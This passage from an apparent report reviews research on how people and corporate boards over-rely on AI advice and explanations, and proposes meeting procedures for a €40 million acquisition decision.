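| What participants saw | Correct advice they followed | Wrong advice they overrode | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice, with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice and two extra assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| All three, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the extra assessments. Mishra and colleagues count every right decision as appropriate reliance, so by their measure appropriate reliance improved. But the table suggests that people did not get better at telling good advice from bad. In the first comparison, they followed about 4 points more of the correct advice and overrode about 4 points less of the wrong advice. Since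 three quarters of the advice was correct, this gives

0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points

The formula accounts for almost all of the improvement. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered scores by 2 points. A participant who followed every recommendation without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups.

The combined effect of explanations only just passed the statistical test that the researchers had registered in advance. They detected no difference between the effects on correct and wrong advice. However, only about 960 of the 3,840 decisions involved wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

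More worryingly, when the extra assessments from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them made people override much less of the wrong advice (25.0% instead of 37.5%), though people also followed more of the correct advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%). Agreement was no reason to trust the AI more, because the researchers had made it equally accurate whether or not the two assessments matched. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Both came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions. The 68% in the finance paper and the 68% in the summary are not independent either.

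Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. An earlier meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues also cite, found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not improve it further. The two results can both be true because the first compares assisted people with the better of person or AI, and the second compares them with unassisted people. In the test with fake reviews, for example, AI help raised people's score from 51.1% to 74.6%, which was still below the AI's 87.0%. Since the manufacturer's directors have to make the decision themselves, the more useful comparison for them is with what they would have decided without AI.

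### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. A person who receives advice can accept it, solve the problem alone, or check the advice. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

effort of checking < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake

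Schemmer and colleagues paid participants an extra 12 cents for each correct answer. The advice was wrong half the time, so someone who always answered correctly would have earned only 6 cents more per review than someone who accepted all the advice. Participants therefore had little financial reason to try hard.

On this account, many earlier explanations failed because reading them was almost as much work as doing the task. If an AI answers a question about a passage and adds a paragraph of reasons, the user has to read both the paragraph and the passage to check the answer. Explanations should help more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

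Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right for 80% of the mazes. In some groups, the screen also highlighted the AI's proposed path, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no notable difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. In later experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path rather than one written out as "left, up, right, up". It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

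These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. People can confirm the answer by checking that the highlighted path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, so the path would help even if it did not faithfully describe the AI's calculation. A SHAP chart, by contrast, can describe the model's calculation correctly without giving a director any way to confirm the forecast.

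In most office work, the source document is the closest thing to a highlighted path. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, stated how certain it was, and was right half the time. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research".

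| Explanation | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a restatement of the verdict | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt | 71.4% | 32.1% |

All three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

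Putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to see outside sources, only 10% to 28% did. But they gave every participant access to the evidence, so their experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it. Participants could also choose "do more research" without doing any, whereas a board that postpones a purchase may lose the chance to make it.

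Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the AI more followed it more often, but also that, within each of the three groups, those who trusted it more followed it less often. These results are hard to reconcile, and one of them may be a mistake.

### How well the effort account fits the experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the most promising way to reconcile these findings. In their account, an explanation helps people catch errors if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem. Mishra and colleagues report that Fok and Weld (2024) take a similar view. When an explanation doesn't make checking easier, people may treat it as a sign that the AI is competent. In other research that Mishra and colleagues cite, explanations with no useful content still increased trust. In a related finding, after Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from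 the evidence, some participants' comments showed that they took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

The table compares this account with the experiments.

| Task | Did the explanation make the answer easy to verify? | What happened | Does the account fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | No, it showed the model's workings | People noticed fewer large errors | Partly |
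| Hotel reviews | Hardly, since a highlighted word doesn't prove a review is fake | People accepted more correct advice, with no clear change in resistance | Unclear |
| Beer reviews and law school questions | No, it took about as much effort as the task | People accepted more advice, right or wrong | Yes |
| Book reviews | No | People did better when the AI was wrong | No |
| Mazes, 25 by 25 | Yes | No notable difference | No |
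| Mazes, 50 by 50 | Yes | People accepted less wrong advice | Yes |
| Fact-checks | The evidence did, but the explanations added little | Explanations made no clear difference | Yes, loosely |
| Used cars | No, it did not establish a fair price | People followed more advice, with no sign of better judgement | Yes |

The book reviews are the clearest exception. People caught more of the AI's errors there than on the beer reviews, even though the highlighted words made checking no easier. If Bansal and colleagues are right that the errors were obvious, the reader's prior knowledge matters as well as the effort of checking. A director who knows the rival's industry may recognize a weak explanation that would persuade a newcomer.

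In the house-price experiment, people got worse at noticing errors when they could see the model's workings, whereas the account predicts only that seeing them would not help. Explaining this result requires the further assumption that attention is limited, so people who spend time studying the model have less time to study the house. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a benefit in the 25-by-25 mazes but did not find one. Those mazes may still have been easy enough for people to solve unaided, but nobody could have predicted this from the account alone.

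It is also easier to fit this account to old results than to test it. Of these experiments, only those with mazes deliberately varied the effort of checking. For the others, the answers in the second column are judgements made after the results were known, and a critic could dispute several of them. Another study that Mishra and colleagues cite provides some independent support. It found that inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. Contradictions are easy to spot, and board members are already expected to look for them under the German plausibility check.

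None of these participants had to decide whether to spend €40 million. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Directors have more to lose than online workers, and the maze experiments suggest that higher stakes make people check more. But checking a takeover takes far longer than checking a maze, and directors decide in a group.

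### What directors can and cannot verify

If the effort account is roughly right, it has different implications for the manufacturer's two AI outputs. A director can check many of the summary's claims against the board pack. If the relevant sentence from the pack appears beside the claim of €2 million in yearly savings, she needs perhaps a minute to see that the savings depend on first closing a factory. She can use this kind of explanation, like the highlighted path, without knowing how the language model works.

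She can't verify the 68% this way, because the outcome lies in the future. She can check some facts in an attribution chart, such as whether €40 million is eight times the rival's yearly earnings, but she can't confirm that the low price should add 13 points. She is more likely to take the chart as a sign of competence, which is a good reason to read it alongside the model's unimpressive test results.

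Quotations beside the summary's statements don't make it easier to find the lawsuit on page 312, which the summary omits. A list of every legal claim in the pack, with page numbers, would cut the search to a few minutes, as long as the list included that lawsuit.

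## What is known about executives and boards

Most experiments on explanations used online workers, who made small decisions alone and lost a few cents if they were wrong. A few researchers have studied executives, who resemble directors much more closely, but nearly all of these studies tested something other than explanations.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), in *Harvard Business Review*, describes the best-known experiment. About 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, and each forecast the price a month later. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the researchers then split the participants at random. Half discussed the share in small groups without AI, while the other half consulted ChatGPT and were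 told not to talk to anybody. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

The two halves started with similar expectations. After consulting ChatGPT, the executives raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the revised forecasts proved less accurate than the original ones for the ChatGPT users and more accurate for the discussion groups. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. This measure is indirect, because someone can copy a precise figure from a chatbot without feeling sure of it.

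The experiment compared people who used ChatGPT on their own with people who talked with colleagues and had no AI, so the lack of conversation may explain part of the difference. Directors usually have both AI and colleagues, since they prepare alone and then meet. The researchers recommend combining the two but did not test this.

The result on accuracy also depends on a single share. Nvidia's price evidently ended below what most participants had expected, so those who lowered their forecasts were bound to look more accurate. If the price had soared, ChatGPT's optimism might have looked accurate instead. However, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models extrapolate recent trends too far, and that their forecasts are too optimistic and their ranges too narrow, so the executives may simply have accepted biased advice.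 The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data, which current systems can look up.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the detail and authoritative tone of ChatGPT's answers impressed the executives. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT's reasons did any harm, because nobody received the same forecast without the detail.

### Investment and strategy decisions on paper

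Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. They argue that advice from an AI system changes what people choose and distorts how they see the outcome. If the AI label alone has this effect, the disclosure that Bell recommends could backfire, because a director who learns that a model produced the 68% might give it more weight.

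However, a changed choice isn't necessarily a worse one. An imaginary investment usually has no known right answer, so an experiment like this can show that AI advice influences executives, but not that they accept it when it is wrong. Influence alone isn't evidence of the "overreliance" in the paper's title.

*Beyond Black Boxes* describes a much larger randomised experiment, in which 976 managers worked on a strategic problem with Aristotle (a system of several AI agents built for strategic reasoning), a general AI assistant, or no AI. Both kinds of AI made managers more confident in their strategies, but experts and language models did not rate those strategies as better or more likely to succeed than those of managers without AI. This result supports the Nvidia finding about confidence and cannot be explained by the movement of one share price.

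### ChatGPT in the meetings of a shoe company

For *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) observed real decisions by joining executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with revenue of $85 million, for about a year from October 2023. Despite the title, these were meetings of managers, not of a board of directors, but the decisions were large enough for a board. During that year the company decided to stop making its own shoes, close a plant that had stood at its headquarters for more than 50 years, sell a factory in Slovakia and enter the American market.

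The researchers tried three ways of using ChatGPT. They gave it the agenda in advance and showed the executives its questions and arguments, they typed in requests during the discussion, and they put the executives' questions to it afterwards. When nobody guided ChatGPT, the executives found its suggestions obvious or clichéd. They found its output much more useful when an experienced strategy adviser guided it. They most valued the pauses while they waited for ChatGPT to respond. The two brothers who run the company had worked together so long that they could almost finish each other's sentences, and the wait made them stop and think.

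In the same meetings, ChatGPT listed many matters to settle before an announcement but left out the legal implications, and nobody else raised them. The executives had to find a solution afterwards. Stadler and Reeves call this a "completeness illusion" and think the team might normally have remembered the legal questions but had begun to rely on ChatGPT's long lists. The manufacturer's summary could cause the same mistake. It includes so many of the material facts (41 of 50) that a director could easily assume it would mention any serious lawsuit.

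The Giesswein evidence comes from a single company, with no comparable meetings held without ChatGPT. The researchers judged success by interviewing the two brothers, who had agreed to the trial because they hoped it would help. Some of the benefit may have come from the human adviser. We can't know whether the brothers would have thought of the legal questions on their own, but the omission did occur while executives were making a real decision.

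*The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), an article from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, describes how a family-controlled European company with independent directors used AI to question its board's thinking before two major decisions. The account comes from a practitioner who took part, and it does not compare the board with one that had no AI.

### One AI board against six human ones

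Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, asked whether AI could do the board's job. Researchers at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, reports that each board met for two hours, and that human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all of them, though the assessors thought it handled personal relationships poorly.

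The comparison is weaker than the headline suggests. There was only one AI board, and a second might have done worse. Boards could earn higher ratings by doing things that language models do easily, such as quoting figures and listing next steps, and the ratings don't measure whether a decision would have worked. The human boards also received no AI advice, so the experiment didn't test how much boards rely on such advice.

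The assessors noted the human boards' "limited engagement with the pre-read", even though the boards had only one case to study rather than a 400-page pack.

### Experienced evaluators who saw the AI's reasons

In the closest test of explanations, 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Some had no AI advice, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts.

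Computerworld's *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports that evaluators were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with reasons, and that they did better without the reasons. This fits the argument that explanations help only if they make advice easier to check. A fluent paragraph about an invention's promise doesn't give the reader a quick way to check whether the invention is promising.

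But "wrong" here means that the AI disagreed with four experts. Lane (2025) points out in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that people who evaluate creative ideas often combine several opinions because there is no single correct answer. Some evaluators may have accepted an argument that the experts had overlooked. Someone screening dozens of entries also has less reason to investigate each one than a director has to investigate a €40 million purchase.

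### Deciding as a group

A board could catch more errors than one person because its members know different things, or it could catch fewer if each director assumes that somebody else has checked. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 online workers who decided alone with 92 small groups that had to agree in a chat room. Everyone predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with a prediction from COMPAS on the screen.

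The groups followed COMPAS more often than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. COMPAS was right in about 57% of the cases in the experiment. By the same arithmetic as for the used cars, a group that followed 10 percentage points more of COMPAS's advice, right and wrong alike, would be only 1.4 points more accurate. With six cases per person or group, an effect that small would be very hard to detect.

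The chat records suggest that groups followed the advice because members used the prediction as a starting point and sometimes let it break the tie when they disagreed. If the manufacturer's directors are split over the price, they could likewise use the 68% to settle the argument without anyone having examined it. Groups whose members thought differently from one another relied less on COMPAS but were no more accurate, apparently because they rejected good advice along with bad. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned wrong advice.

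This seems to conflict with the Nvidia experiment, where discussion improved the forecasts. That may be because those executives talked without any AI advice, while Chiang's groups saw the prediction before they spoke. Directors who all read the same AI summary before the meeting are more like Chiang's groups.

This evidence suggests that deciding together would raise a board's overreliance on AI somewhat, but the inference is weak. The participants were anonymous strangers who could earn $0.40 for each correct answer, and their groups had no chair or specialists. A board with a litigation lawyer might well find the lawsuit. The comparison between groups and individuals also wasn't perfectly random, because people who waited more than five minutes for partners worked alone instead.

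### Personal accountability

Directors can be sued or disqualified, which ought to make them careful. In the 1990s, psychologists tested a similar idea with pilots and students. They used the term automation bias for the habit of letting a machine's prompts replace one's own checking. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy with two sets of participants and reported that it helped those who saw themselves as accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites a later paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but finds surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automated systems.

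The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated airline-type cockpits and placed extra demands on some of them to account for their performance. The demands made no significant difference. A later analysis found better results among pilots who said they felt accountable, but those pilots may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots are probably a better guide to directors than students are, because both pilots and directors already carry heavy responsibility, and one more reminder of it may add little.

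How directors treat advice also depends on what they expect to answer for. A director who expects a court to ask what she checked has a reason to open the legal report, but one who mainly fears standing out may find it safer to agree with the advice. If she approves a purchase that the model, the summary and the managers all supported, she shares the blame if it fails. If she rejects it and a competitor makes a fortune from the same purchase, she has to defend her choice alone.

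Accountability should therefore reduce overreliance when directors expect to be asked how they checked the advice, but it could increase overreliance when they expect to be asked why they departed from it. The laboratory evidence supports the first effect, though inconsistently. None of these experiments tested the second, which rests on argument alone.

### Little time and second-hand information

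Directors have to divide their attention among many subjects. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out several simulated flying tasks at once. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

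The aid also gave wrong instructions on six other events. The students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges in front of them were always accurate. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. The aid still helped overall, raising the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

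The manufacturer's directors are worse off than the students in one respect, because they have no gauge that they know to be accurate. Their main check on the summary is the board pack, and managers wrote both the pack and the request that produced the summary. AI can also make directors more dependent on managers for information. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) cites an international survey in which chief executives used AI more often than other executives. If the manufacturer's chief executive developed the proposal with a language model, a director who checks it with a similar model may miss the same problems.

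Non-executive directors can offer knowledge from outside the company, but explanations of an AI's recommendations may make them less likely to use it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI's reasoning trusted the AI more and made less use of private or local knowledge that it could not observe. For example, a director who has heard that a rival's largest customer is leaving could read a persuasive page about profit margins and decide that the rumour no longer matters.

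Second-hand information and lack of time should both make directors more likely to over-rely on AI recommendations. This is the safest of the inferences about boards, because the events the students missed, the legal questions forgotten at Giesswein and the effort of checking a long board pack all support it. The size of the effect is unknown. Unlike the students, directors can postpone the decision and ask for better papers.

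### What carries over to directors

No published controlled trial appears to have compared AI advice with and without explanations among sitting directors making a real or realistic board decision. The table shows what the closest studies compared.

| Study | Who decided | Decision | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Managers and executives | Forecast of one share price | ChatGPT or a discussion with colleagues |
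| Keding and Meissner | Senior executives | Imaginary research investment | Responses to AI-based advice |
| *Beyond Black Boxes* | Managers | Strategic exercise | Two kinds of AI help, or none |
| Stadler and Reeves | Executives of one company | Real decisions on factories and markets | Ways of using ChatGPT |
| Yakubovich and colleagues | Executives, or AI agents | Business case | Human boards or an AI board |
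| Okoone | Experienced evaluators | Contest entries | No advice, advice alone, or advice with reasons |
| Chiang and colleagues | Online workers | Risk of reoffending | Individuals or groups |

Only the contest experiment varied explanations, and its participants were not directors.

A proper trial would be difficult to run. Directors on the same board influence one another, so the researchers would have to count each board as a single observation. A trial with 50 boards that received explanations and 50 that didn't would require 900 directors, assuming nine per board. If each board made one decision on bad advice, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to about 77% in the share of boards that accepted the advice.

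Two surveys measured directors' and executives' attitudes toward AI, but not how much they rely on it. In Norway, Lang and colleagues found that 53% of board members were comfortable with AI as decision support, but only 13% with AI as a decision-maker. The International Bar Association cites a survey by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends.

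The finding about omissions is the most likely to apply to executives and boards, because it depends only on people looking less carefully for problems when a system normally points them out. It appeared among students in a laboratory and, in less rigorous research, among executives at work. Expertise may not remove the problem, since wrong advice reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience in a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023).

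The risk that reasons make bad advice more persuasive also applies to boards, because it appeared among both online workers and experienced evaluators. The percentages don't apply, because they depend on how often the AI was wrong, how hard the task was and how easily people could check the answer, all of which differ for an acquisition. No one knows whether discussion in a real boardroom would cancel the effect or strengthen it. If a supplier tells the manufacturer that its explanations help directors make better decisions, the board should ask whether the supplier tested them on directors and whether the test included wrong advice.

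## Presenting AI advice at a meeting and measuring reliance on it

The manufacturer's board can't wait for a trial on directors before it votes on the €40 million purchase. It can borrow methods that researchers have tried on other people, if it knows how well each one worked. Four such steps fit into a board's timetable if the company secretary sends the papers in stages before a Friday vote:

| When | What happens |
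|---|---|
| Monday of the week before | The secretary sends the source papers, without the 68%, the AI summary or management's recommendation |
| Friday of the week before | Each director privately records a provisional view, and the secretary then releases a sheet of evidence for and against each option |
| Monday | Directors receive the AI advice, with a statement of which parts AI produced and who checked them |
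| Friday | Somebody argues against the advice, then the board discusses it and votes |

The secretary has to hold back management's recommendation as well, because a director who has already read "we should buy" can't form an independent first view. She also has to shorten the source papers so that directors can read them in five days.

### Recording a view first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with AI advice. The study showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.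 Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

When the AI was wrong, people without AI help found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately found it only 8% of the time, and people in the three forcing groups 27%. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), probably because people also followed good advice slightly less often. Making people choose first did not work significantly better than making them wait or click.

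Participants were less satisfied with the forcing designs and rated them as more complex. Those who liked and trusted their version most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. Complaints from the manufacturer's directors about the extra step would therefore be poor evidence that it isn't working.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit varied with participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition and from 3% to 6% among those with a low need, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove.

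Experts may react differently. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who decided first used AI advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. A director who has written "refuse" might likewise defend that answer against a good argument. The form could therefore ask for a provisional vote, an estimated chance of success and one fact that would change the director's mind. It is a guess that the last question would help, but it adds only one line to the form.

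### Evidence before a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each option they are considering, usually without recommending one. He compares it to a friend who asks what you plan to do and then points out the plan's strengths and weaknesses, and most current systems to a friend who announces an answer and defends it. When he described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred the second.

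People may choose differently when they have work to do. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations.

 

Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people are accountable and have time to explore. The purchase fits this description well. He also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers formed an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The study supports asking directors for their view before giving them the evidence against it.

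Le and colleagues built a version that scores each piece of evidence e for a hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [ P(e given h) ÷ P(e given not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 60% of successful past deals had a price below nine times earnings, compared with 30% of failed ones. The ratio is 2, so the rival's low price has a weight of +0.69. If 5% of successful deals and 15% of failed ones involved a large lawsuit, the ratio is one third and the lawsuit's weight is −1.10. The two weights add up to −0.41. If half of all deals succeed, these two facts alone imply a 40% chance of success.

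Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent once the outcome is known. If the rival is cheap because of the lawsuit, that assumption fails and the 40% is unreliable. The sheet could also replace the numbers with words, using the seven-step scale from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour" that Le and colleagues describe. Either way, the directors would learn about the lawsuit before they saw a forecast that does not account for it.

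Le and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence on all three price levels but no prediction. The third group made better decisions than the first and followed the model less when it was wrong, but also rejected slightly more of its correct predictions. People in the third group focused more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge. A board that does the same could overlook information that no evidence sheet can list, such as a rumour that a customer privately plans to leave. A director who has already written down the rumour is less likely to overlook it.

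The wording of the agenda question may also affect how much directors rely on the AI. In pilot sessions for their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether a claim was true, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted people to engage with the AI, so they asked instead whether to use its prediction. A board usually wants to focus on the evidence, so the chair should ask "Should we buy the rival for €40 million?" instead of "Do we accept the recommendation?"

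### Arguing the opposite case

A devil's advocate argues against a position so that a group has to test it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*. They formed 120 groups from 350 online participants, who predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a prediction alone, saw an AI's prediction and then joined a group chat. In most groups, a chatbot challenged either the AI's prediction or the majority's first view. It either asked three questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

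Of the four designs, only the one in which the chatbot challenged the AI and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a chatbot. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and with four designs, chance alone would produce at least one significant result, in either direction, nearly one time in five. None of the designs significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

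The gain came mainly from cases similar to those the AI was trained on. The chatbot did not reliably help with an unfamiliar type of defendant, for whom the AI was right only 37.5% of the time. The purchase is closer to the unfamiliar type, because the finance team's model had few deals of this size in its data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might do better if it were given information about the AI's training data. The manufacturer should therefore tell whoever argues the opposite case, person or machine, that only four of the model's 60 test deals cost more than €20 million.

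Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lower than members of the other groups did. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information lower, at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a chatbot. Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument caused discomfort. Some participants stopped listening when the chatbot repeated itself.

A person can argue against the proposal instead of AI. Chiang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that dissent persuades most when the speaker believes it, and that people who only play the role of dissenter may worry about being accepted by the group. If one of the manufacturer's directors doubts the purchase, the chair should ask that director to speak first, and use AI only if no director has doubts. Birchall reports that the head of Diligent, which sells board software, sees an advantage in AI sparing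 boards "awkward" arguments. But a board that leaves every objection to AI, which it can easily ignore, may hear fewer sincere objections.

Some designs use AI to help a human dissenter. In the system described in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), the AI presents a minority member's objection as its own, so the member doesn't have to speak up. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) considers counterarguments and mediation for groups whose members have unequal power. Such designs could suit a board with a dominant chief executive, but directors might want to know whether an objection comes from a colleague with relevant experience.

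An AI can also guide a discussion without giving advice about the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others didn't have, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat without knowing the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or suggest an alternative when the group agreed too quickly.

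All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without AI and 56.5% of those with it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, but participants preferred the shared version. Groups that used it also revealed more private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7). This could help a board if one director has heard that the rival's largest customer is leaving.

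However, the experiment tested the three kinds of message together, so it can't show whether the devil's advocate helped. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the AI made unanimous votes more common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more agreement among members who would have chosen well anyway. The groups also had no AI recommendation to accept or reject.

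Timing is also difficult. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that current systems do not fully understand the dynamics of a live discussion. The manufacturer could avoid interruptions by letting the opposing speaker talk for ten minutes before the discussion and reply after it.

### Stating what AI produced and who checked it

The case for this step is mainly legal. Australian judges have called for transparent use of AI, and managers who disclose it make clear who answers for the result. Management's statement for the purchase might read:

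> The finance team's model produced the 68%, and an analyst outside the deal team reran it. A language model wrote the summary from all 400 pages. Our checks found three claims that the pack does not support and nine missing facts, including the €5 million lawsuit on page 312. We list them all below. The finance director approved this version and will answer questions about it.

Telling directors only that the advice was "checked by the finance team" could make them less careful, because they learn that somebody checked it but not what the check found.

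*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to an AI's advice. Showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice less when it was wrong, but people who saw a display of its past performance still tended to follow wrong advice. Directors still need the model's track record, so the finance director should explain it in words.

### How far these steps have been tested

The experiments on recording a view first and on evaluative AI used online participants who decided alone. The experiments on AI devil's advocates and facilitators used small online groups. The nearest evidence from boardrooms is Birchall's anecdotes, such as the one about the director who has AI argue against every deal, and nobody measured whether those decisions improved. None of these studies tested the effect of including a statement of what AI produced.

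Directors might do better than online workers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, when people saw a wrong AI label, experienced tutors made errors in 66% of cases and online participants in about 76%. The two groups did not differ significantly when they saw only written reasons. Both groups also answered short questions, and *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) notes that most earlier studies of language models as decision aids used simple or generic tasks.

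The manufacturer also can't assume that a sensible-sounding step will help. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, made it worse in five, and had no clear effect in six. A board that adopts the procedure therefore has a reason to measure its own reliance on the AI's advice.

### Forty practice cases

Suppose the secretary chooses 40 past deals with known outcomes so that the AI's advice is right in 30 of them. For each deal, the directors vote privately to approve or refuse, then see the advice and vote again. She counts the majority's answer as the board's. Assume the board doesn't change its answer when it already agrees with the AI.

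She then repeats the exercise with explanations, using 40 new but similar deals because the directors would remember the first set. For simplicity, this example assumes the board's first answers are equally good both times.

| Board's correct answers | AI right (30 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| After the advice | 27 | 4 | 31 |
| After the advice with explanations | 29 | 3 | 32 |

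Without explanations, the board starts wrong in 12 of the 30 cases where the AI is right and switches to the AI's answer in nine of them, so its switching rate is 75%. It starts right in eight of the ten cases where the AI is wrong and keeps its answer in four of them, so its resistance rate is 50%. It finishes with 18 + 9 + 4 = 31 correct answers, one more than the AI alone.

With explanations, the board switches in 11 of the 12 cases (92%) but holds its view in only 3 of the 8 (38%). A supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations raised the score to 32, even though the board became worse at resisting the AI's mistakes.

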